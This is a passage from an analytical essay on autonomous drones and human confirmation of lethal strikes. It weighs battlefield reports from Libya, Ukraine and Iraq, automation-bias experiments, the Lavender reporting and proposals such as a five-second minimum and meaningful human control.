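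The same release describes a test that came closer to measuring a hit rate. Drones from seven companies each had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

If a drone hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so a drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. If all seven systems had been that poor, the chance of six or more passing would have been only about 6%. Most of them were probably better than that, at least on a test range against the expected kind of vehicle. The ministry's description doesn't mention any decoys or civilian vehicles that the drones had to leave alone.

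In another ministry trial, drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 km and attacked targets under jamming. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* reports "high effectiveness" for some of them, but that phrase doesn't give a hit rate either.

These figures support letting software steer a drone after a person has chosen the target. Showing that armies should also let the drone choose would require comparing drones that lock onto a target marked by an operator with drones that pick their own, in the same conditions. The maker's and the ministry's figures don't include that comparison.

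Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, armed drones with a range of over 200 km, against targets inside Russia in three months, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet has an optical system for detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. Its crews may still choose each target before launch, so the drone's wide use does not show that armies have handed that choice to software.

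### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely publicised report of a drone hunting people by itself came from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described fighting the year before, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones, including a Turkish quadcopter called the Kargu-2, had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said its users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

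The panel monitored the arms embargo on Libya, so it had to establish that the Kargu-2 was in the country and who had supplied it. It had much less need to find out how the drone had selected a target on a particular day. The panel had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate what the drone could do, but the manufacturer, STM, had a reason to play down the report when it later said that the drone attacks only if an operator gives the command.

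An attack without a data link does not prove that software selected the target, since terminal guidance also works without a link. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone searches for its own target, but it describes what the weapon can do, not what it did to a particular soldier. The panel also mentioned remotely piloted aircraft in the same passage, so either kind of weapon could have killed a soldier who died in the retreat. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a 2026 Ukrainian news report, notes that nobody had confirmed any deaths from autonomous use of the Kargu-2. The panel's report is therefore reasonable evidence that a weapon able to attack without a link had reached a battlefield, but poor evidence that it had killed anyone it selected.

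### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The second report is of machines that did kill soldiers, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front in about ten minutes, as Главком recounts, and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

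If his account is right, the software selected whom to kill within an area and time that people had chosen. Nobody confirmed a target or could have vetoed an attack.

Ukrainians then sent piloted drones to inspect the area. They found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He described no other physical evidence. No video of the attack or other proof has appeared, according to 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Both armies were shelling and bombing that part of the front, so the soldiers found there could have died in another attack. The evidence would be stronger if the Ukrainians had published pictures of the same ground from just before the test.

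Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story. He makes drones and is now developing interceptors that, under Ukraine's rules, still need a person to confirm the attack. He told reporters that officials and defence companies were discussing whether to relax those rules, and a dramatic success for autonomous drones would strengthen the case for doing so. But his disclosure was awkward for his government, whose position is that a human makes the final decision, and he made it at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Because people seldom invent stories that embarrass their hosts, this gives his account some credibility.

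The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that such attacks are hard to verify because a drone without a link may leave no operator logs or video. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence so far that soldiers have died this way.

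By his own account, the test was less impressive than he made it sound. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, he didn't mention anything that the other seven hit. An aerial inspection afterwards couldn't show whether a soldier was already wounded or had his hands up when the drone reached him. The drone would have attacked him in either case, because in that mode it attacks everything the software recognises.

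Tom's Hardware reports that one academic concluded the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is more effective, because the mission was never repeated. This inference is weak. According to 24tv.ua, the mission wasn't repeated because of rules against letting AI make the final decision, and those rules would have prevented a second mission whether or not the first succeeded.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

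The third report has the best evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the New York Times that the drone, one of about six, had been flying without a pilot towards a petrol station 14 km from the front.

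The drones had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting, so nobody was flying them by radio. That would also be true of an older kind of drone that flies to coordinates. Inside, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. But a drone can also use such a computer only to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and the investigators did find terrain images for this. The evidence that the drone selected its own target comes from the code. Ukrainian officials said that the computer was unencrypted and that its code showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

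Reporters saw the debris of two Russian drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the original article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of the code also comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless. Their account may still be true, and the computers are consistent with it.

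Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. She called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is harder to establish what the software on this drone had selected before the drone exploded. Ukraine said Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. Fedorov, by then a former minister, said Ukraine was running its own tests of self-targeting systems in Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

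Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines "are making decisions to strike". This is true only of the last and narrowest decision. On the investigators' account, people made these choices:

- to attack Zaporizhzhia, and when
- to send this drone to a particular petrol station
- to train the software to attack certain kinds of object, such as propane tanks
- to launch without any means of calling the drone back

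The software kept the drone on course and was meant to pick the exact object to hit once the drone got close. This makes the drone an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because nobody had selected the individual tank. But it had much less freedom than the drones in Kokhanovskyy's account. It was probably aimed at an object, and no published evidence suggests that it selected any of the three people it killed.

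Choosing to attack a petrol station matters more, morally and legally, than choosing which of two tanks there to hit. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, though it can become a military objective if an army depends on its fuel. Local air-defence officials said Russia had been aiming its test drones at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as fuel pumps. If the station was a civilian object, the attack was already unlawful when the operators launched the drone, regardless of what its software did later.

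### Whether a confirmation would have prevented the deaths

The drone seems to have missed. Kramer writes that it crashed into a wall while trying to navigate towards the station, and The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building. It exploded near people sheltering there. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore probably a navigation failure rather than an error in recognising propane tanks.

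If the drone had carried a working link and needed an operator's approval of the tank before the final dive, the operator would have seen a propane tank at the station his own side had told the drone to attack. He would very probably have approved it, and the drone might then have hit the same wall. If the drone hit the wall before finding a tank, he would never have received a picture to approve.

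Human confirmation could have helped in one way, if the designers had made the warhead arm only after approval. A drone that crashed before approval might then have broken a window instead of killing three people. But engineers could build the same fuse safety feature into a drone that needs no approval, for instance by keeping the warhead unarmed until the software has a clear view of the target.

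A pilot with live video might have steered around the building. He might also have seen people nearby and turned away, but he may not have cared about them, since he would have been working for people who had sent explosives to a petrol station in a city. Either way, he would have been flying the drone, not just confirming its target.

The case therefore doesn't show that confirmation saves lives, and it is also poor evidence for the opposite view. Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can see before it strikes is safer than a shell that can't. This drone had a camera and still exploded beside civilians. One crash of an experimental weapon is too little evidence to compare such drones with shells, but it does show that hitting a target safely takes more than recognising it.

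### Keeping a person's decision under jamming

The most direct way to defeat jamming is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. The drone unwinds the thin cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. They give the pilot everything needed to confirm an attack, including a clear picture and the ability to break off until the last second. However, the cable adds weight and can snag or snap.

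The range of these drones is growing. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers are fitting fibre-optic cable to cheaper drones. Some fibre-optic drones reportedly also relay signals to other drones, extending their range to as much as 60 km. Russia has also used mesh networks, in which nearby drones pass on each other's signals, and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. These methods are of little use to a Hornet flying 200 km into Russia.

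Another option is for a person to choose the target before the link fails. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target and the drone flies the last 500 metres without the link. At 25 metres per second, this takes 20 seconds. A truck can drive 200 metres in that time, but the pilot's decision to attack it will usually still be valid. A soldier on foot, however, may surrender during those 20 seconds, when the pilot can no longer call off the drone. Terminal guidance also fails when jamming cuts the video several kilometres from the target, before the pilot can see anything to mark.

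If the target can't move, a person can choose it before launch. Propane tanks don't move, and the Zaporizhzhia drone already carried images of the terrain. Its operators could have picked out one tank from an aerial photograph and given the drone a picture of it before launch, without needing a radio link, although this would not have protected the people beside the wall. Jamming is therefore a weak reason to let software choose among fixed targets that the attacker has already photographed. It is a much better reason when the targets move, as trucks and soldiers do.

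For those targets, an army could still make its drones abort whenever they lose the link before a person has approved an attack. A drone could fly home, land, or disarm its warhead and crash in an empty field. The more often the link fails, the more hits the army gives up. Suppose that 40 of every 100 drones keep their link long enough for a pilot to mark a target, and half of those hit it, which gives the army 20 hits. If the other 60 attack whatever their software selects, and 40% of them hit a proper target, the army gets another 24.

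If one in ten of the same 60 drones hits something it should have left alone, the 24 extra hits come with six wrong strikes. Those strikes might only waste drones on trucks that were already burnt out, or they might kill people in ambulances. Autonomy adds fewer hits when more drones stay connected. If relays or cables let 90 of the 100 drones keep their connection, confirmed attacks produce 45 hits, and only ten drones are left to attack on their own.

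These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to get. A commander would need to know how many drones lose their link before the pilot can mark a target, how many of those could return and fly again, and how often the software picks the wrong target among the vehicles and people actually on that part of the front. Aborting also lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming drones he cannot shoot down. Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine will lose if Russia uses AI for decisions and Ukraine refuses to, because human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". In his own company's test, the pilot chose the car during the flight and the drone carried out the rest of the attack.

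## Whether human confirmation prevents wrongful killing

Human confirmation delays strikes and causes some opportunities to strike to be lost. Its defenders assume that, in return, a person who must approve each target will catch the machine's mistakes. But that person may lack the information to see that the machine is wrong, or may have it and defer to the machine anyway. Psychologists call this deference automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

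### How many mistakes a reviewer removes

Suppose software scans 10,000 people in a town, 100 of whom are combatants. It flags 95% of the combatants and 2% of the civilians. Because there are 9,900 civilians, it flags 198 civilians and 95 combatants, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are civilians.

An operator then reviews every flag. A careful operator rejects 90% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones. A hasty operator also rejects 5% of the true flags, but only 20% of the false ones.

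| Who decides | Combatants attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilians as a share of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Software and a careful operator | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Software and a hasty operator | 90 | 158 | 64% |

The careful operator spares 178 civilians but lets about five combatants go, while the hasty one spares 40 civilians. Both look at every target and press a button, so both comply with a rule that requires only an approval.

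In general, the number of civilians attacked is

*C* × *f* × (1 − *r*),

where *C* is the number of civilians scanned, *f* is the share of them that the software flags, and *r* is the share of false flags that the operator rejects. An army could match the careful operator's result without any operator if engineers cut *f* from 2% to 0.2%.

Better software can also lead to more attacks on civilians if it makes the operator less careful. If engineers halve *f* to 1%, the software flags 99 civilians. An operator who trusts it and rejects only 20% of those flags approves attacks on 79 of them, four times as many as the careful operator approved with the worse software. This is a realistic worry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accept more wrong outputs from automation that is consistently highly accurate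 than from automation whose accuracy varies.

If 5,000 of the 10,000 people in view were combatants, the same software would flag 4,750 of them and only 100 civilians. An operator therefore has the most mistakes to catch where nearly everyone is a civilian, as in a town under occupation.

### Experiments with bad advice

The values of *r* in this example are invented. Psychologists have tried to measure something close to *r* by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

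Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people act as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of places for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol had been on it. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

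In a university sample of 135 people, participants reversed their decision about killing in 61.9% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In an online sample of 423, they did so in 66.7%. The university group's answers were right 72.1% of the time before the robot spoke, but 53.8% after it disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65% to 41.3%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A lifelike robot had little more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

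The numbers are alarming, but the task made deference look sensible. Participants could not study the image for longer to check their memory, and nobody told them whether the robot's earlier answers had been right. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who are unsure should often change their answer if they believe an adviser is usually right, but these participants were wrong to believe this of a robot that had given them no evidence of skill. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that they did not model the task on real military targeting.

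Participants switched from "civilian" to "enemy", the change that leads to wrongful killing, less readily than from "enemy" to "civilian". The headline figures combine both changes, so they probably overstate how often the robot persuaded people to fire.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a larger study, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. They could check the advice against their own judgment and change their answer.

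Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. In about half of those rounds the advice would have agreed with them, giving them no reason to change, so they probably switched nearly half the time when it disagreed. The gap between this result and Holbrook's much higher figure is therefore smaller than it looks. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people trust its advice more, while a lot seems to make them trust it less. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most.

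Switching wasn't always an error, because the advice was sometimes right. Most participants were also poor at the task, so it was reasonable for them to take advice from almost any source. On average they got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, which is hardly better than guessing.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

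This is the best evidence that trained people can reject a machine's wrong advice. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians. But the study can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots were common. The test also put cadets, who sat at a computer for a small course credit, under much less pressure than an officer whose colleagues are under fire.

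Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. This result is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet was right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets should have received AI advice in about 520 easy rounds, and random advice should have contradicted them in about 260 of those, but the analysis covers 516.

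If so, 8.3% understates how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because some cadets had already chosen the wrong one. Counting only cases where the first answer was right would raise the civilians' rate more, since they had fewer right answers to begin with, so the cadets' rate would probably still be lower.

A human operator can veto a machine's mistakes, but people also sometimes override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

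Research outside the armed forces also suggests that the reviewer's situation matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine that did used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Expert military reviewers may therefore be less prone to automation bias than a bored conscript who is given hundreds of pictures a shift.

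The military experiments may also make human confirmation look more reliable than it is. Every participant had to commit to an answer before getting the machine's. In a real confirmation, the software usually puts a box around a man and labels him a target before the operator has judged for himself, so the operator has no earlier judgement to defend.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in that war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, a figure consistent with two aircraft among eleven engagements. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the accidents to "a complex mix of human and machine failures" in its introduction to a report on them by the Army psychologist John Hawley.

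Patriot crews had the same problem as the operator in the town. For the first 30 days, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones.

A Patriot crew that examined each alarm might have caught the false ones. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, described the batteries' operation as "largely automatic", MIT Technology Review reports. The panel concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with other sensors' data.

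Accounts of the Tornado shootdown disagree about how much time the Patriot crew had. The British military inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. If so, the crew could have prevented the deaths by waiting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published *Hands on the Trigger*, cites Hawley's report for a much shorter time, under ten seconds from detection to impact. If that figure is right, requiring the crew to confirm the shot would have achieved very little.

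According to the inquiry, the crew were following their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Giving troops a greater role, as the panel recommended, would therefore have required at least different training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

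After the Tornado's loss, the Army tried to put a person back into the decision to fire. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone took a deliberate step. A tactical director then ordered his launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the order triggered an automatic engagement that hit the Navy jet. He had in effect approved an attack unknowingly, because he did not know or had forgotten what the change of status would do.

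This kind of safeguard fails if the act that permits the attack also has another purpose. In the second accident, nobody appears to have asked the director whether the object on his screen was an enemy.

### Lavender and the school in Minab

The best-known claims about human confirmation in a recent war concern Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that marks people in Gaza as suspected fighters. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, often checking little more than that the target was a man. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's marks were wrong.

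If those figures were right, about 3,700 people would have been marked in error. Checking that the target was male could catch only the women among them. A boy, a policeman or a man with the same name as a fighter would pass even if the officer spent ten minutes on the check. On this account, the review was weak mainly because officers checked only the target's sex, and only partly because they did so quickly.

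The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, conclude that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They also conclude that the controversy was really about how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders had decided to require.

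That explanation wouldn't make confirmation look much better, because a reviewer who follows the rules carefully can still approve many civilians as targets if commanders accept weaker evidence. The officers spoke anonymously and the army has an interest in its own account being believed. To settle the matter, outsiders would need review records showing how long officers spent on each target, what they looked at, and how many targets they rejected.

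Such records are also needed to judge the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that targeting errors occurred in the Iran campaign and that it is unclear whether analysts could assess the AI recommendations they received. It cites a letter in which US senators asked the Secretary of Defense about the bombing of a school. None of this establishes who approved the target in Minab or what they saw, so the strike can't yet count as evidence for or against human confirmation.

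### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The exemption addresses the strongest form of the speed argument, since a gun that defends a ship could still fire by itself. It also needs a tight definition, because an army could claim that almost any weapon near the front is defensive and has to fire too quickly for a human to confirm. The waiver could also be applied too broadly. If commanders used it for a whole campaign, Congress would learn how often the rule had applied, but could not return to humans the decisions that machines had already made.

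The evidence for the number is thin. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little more after about seven. One of the works it cites is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the traffic around them. Those drivers need to know where the other cars are, but the study doesn't show that a weapon's operator could judge in five seconds, or even seven, whether a man carrying a tube is a soldier or a plumber.

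The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the group's own account of Patriot. The group argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't absorb and override a recommendation, so it makes no real difference whether the system is in manual or automatic mode. The proposed minimum of five seconds is half that long, and the group concedes that it guarantees nothing and lies at the bottom of the range in which judgement is possible.

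For most attacks on people, the danger is that the five-second minimum would become the normal time. An operator would take 24 minutes to review the 293 people flagged in the example at five seconds each, and a little over 24 hours at five minutes each. A commander in a hurry could choose the five-second review and defend it as legal.

The rule would still be useful because it would make a human decision the default and require anyone who wanted to remove it to give a reason. But Congress would have to make clear that the weapon may not fire if nobody answers within the five seconds. Otherwise a person would have only a brief chance to stop the weapon from firing, and it could fire without anyone's approval.

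Another approach is to regulate the software that informs the operator's decision. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that recommends targets or influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines would address errors that no operator could find in a few seconds, or perhaps at all.

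### What makes a confirmation real

How much time an operator needs depends on the particular judgement, so no single minimum suits every case. They may need a few seconds to judge a tank in an empty field, but an hour of watching to judge a man digging beside a road at night, because what he does next will show whether he is burying a bomb or mending a pipe. Research cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that people also rely more on automation as time runs short.

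More time helps little if the operator has only the picture that misled the software. Suppose that in 120 of the 198 false flags, the civilian looks like a combatant in that picture. An operator who sees nothing else will approve all 120, however long he looks. To catch these errors, he needs independent information, such as another camera angle, an intercepted call, the last hour of video, or a colleague who knows the street. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another. If software replaces most of them, the last officer has to make up for several earlier checks that no longer happen.

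It would also help to hide the software's label until the operator has written down what he sees. The experiments used that order, though they didn't compare it with showing the label first. An army could run that comparison cheaply with its own operators.

Operators' training has to cover how the machine fails. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines air-defence systems, and Americans for Responsible Innovation draws on it to argue that operators need to understand how the system functions, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the output instead of deferring to it. Understanding the system can require quite specific knowledge. The image-recognition software in the Pentagon's Maven system had been trained on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. An operator who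 knew this would have had a reason to distrust a label in Ukraine, even one to which the software assigned high confidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants manufacturers to document such limits before the Pentagon buys a system.

Armies could also test whether the training works by mixing 50 recorded images of known civilians into an operator's queue, with the weapon disconnected for those cases, and counting how many he rejects. If he rejects 45, his estimated *r* is 90%. Counting ordinary approvals doesn't measure *r*, because nobody knows at the time which of them are wrong.

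Finally, the operator must be free to refuse. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures may tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased individual. Pressure can also be indirect. An officer who has to justify every refusal, but none of his approvals, soon learns that it is easier to approve. The careful operator in the example would refuse 183 of the software's 293 targets. A commander who treats those refusals as obstruction will probably end up with a hasty operator instead.

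## Human control without a confirmation for each shot

An operator who approves almost everything the software shows him gives the people on his screen little protection. Some lawyers, officers and campaigners therefore look for human control in the limits that people set before they launch a weapon. Under this middle position, a commander doesn't have to approve each target, but she decides what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the CCW talks asked whether people can in some situations exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

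### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. In April 2013 the group pointed out a conflict in British policy. A minister had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described the move from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and held that such firing could be lawful.

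Article 36's *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) argued that a promise of human control means little by itself, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission. The paper called for meaningful human control over each attack. The operator must have adequate information about the area, the likely effects and the reason for suggesting a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

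Article 36 thus rejected the loosest version of the middle position, which would accept any limits at all. Seven months later, it came closer to accepting a strict version in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), which discusses sensor-fused shells such as the SMArt 155. A gun crew fires the shell over a chosen area, its sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. The group argued that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should be able to know what else there might match, weigh the risk to civilians, and cancel the attack if necessary.

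Later definitions differ over what people should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to use "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", so the phrase could mean control over the weapon, its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets), or each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies it to the critical functions.

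Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two cases in which control is missing. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. By that test, an operator who hastily confirms every target still lacks meaningful control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier reviews to list four elements that definitions tend to share, and approval of each target is not one of them. The four are trained and well-informed operators, a workable means of intervening, predictable and tested technology, and accountability.

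Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that makes dialogue easier. That ambiguity is less helpful to an officer who has to launch fifty drones. If their fifty strikes count as a single attack, her single launch order is the positive action that Article 36 asked for. Article 36 (2016) warned that human legal judgement could become meaningless if states interpret "an attack" more and more broadly. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) avoids this by counting each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, though it treats every attack as starting when the weapon is activated. On that view, the officer must satisfy herself that all fifty attacks are lawful before launching the drones.

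### Judgment and command

The United States prefers the phrase in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that American delegates refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States holds that no fixed threshold suits every weapon and mission. For example, Mako and Al-Thani write that a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city.

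The difference between "appropriate" and "meaningful" is small. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* points out that Article 36 once listed "appropriate" human judgement among terms for the same or similar concepts. The difference between judgment and control matters more. An officer who studies an area for two hours and then launches a drone she can't recall has used her judgment, but she has no control over the drone after launch. A guard who has a stop button but no picture of the scene has some control, but nothing on which to base a judgment. Because the American phrase requires judgment rather than control, it easily accommodates limits set in advance. But it gives no way to tell whether those limits are adequate, beyond the rules of war that apply anyway.

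Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They borrow the idea from mission command, a practice of many Western armies in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she accepts, and lets her subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack. Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different proposal, in which commanders write instructions in advance, much as patients do for their future medical care.

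Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without an answer, and the commander approves this afterwards. They count the episode as a success, which seems right for a rescue.

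In a weapon, the same freedom could defeat the purpose of setting limits. If a tank drives 140 metres beyond a two-kilometre search area while the link is down, a weapon designed to put the commander's intent above her specific orders might follow the tank because she wanted it destroyed. But she may have drawn the boundary there because of a village. She could expect a lieutenant to ask himself why the boundary was there, and he would have to answer for crossing it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust between commander and subordinate doesn't carry over to machines. Mission command may be a good model for choosing a route, but the software should not be able to relax limits on killing.

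### Six limits on one drone

A drone might be allowed to attack only armoured vehicles, inside a square two kilometres on each side, for 20 minutes. It has one warhead. The commander's staff have looked at the square and seen no civilians, and an operator can deactivate the drone as long as the radio link works. Each of these six limits prevents a different error. They closely match the limits in ICRC (2022), a statement of the organisation's position, and the CCW group's draft of December 2025 also lists the first four.

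**Type of target.** The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This guards against a target becoming civilian between launch and strike, as a van could if it carried soldiers at launch and a family an hour later. The software could still mistake something else for a tank, and Article 36 warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match a profile based on engine heat.

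The area boundary keeps the drone away from a village five kilometres off and gives the staff a definite piece of ground to examine, but it does not stop other people from entering that ground.

**Duration.** The 20-minute limit restricts how outdated information about the square can become. But a car at 40 km/h covers 13 km in that time, so a family far from the square at launch could be inside it before the search ends. The limit also doesn't prevent the software from making a mistake in the first minute.

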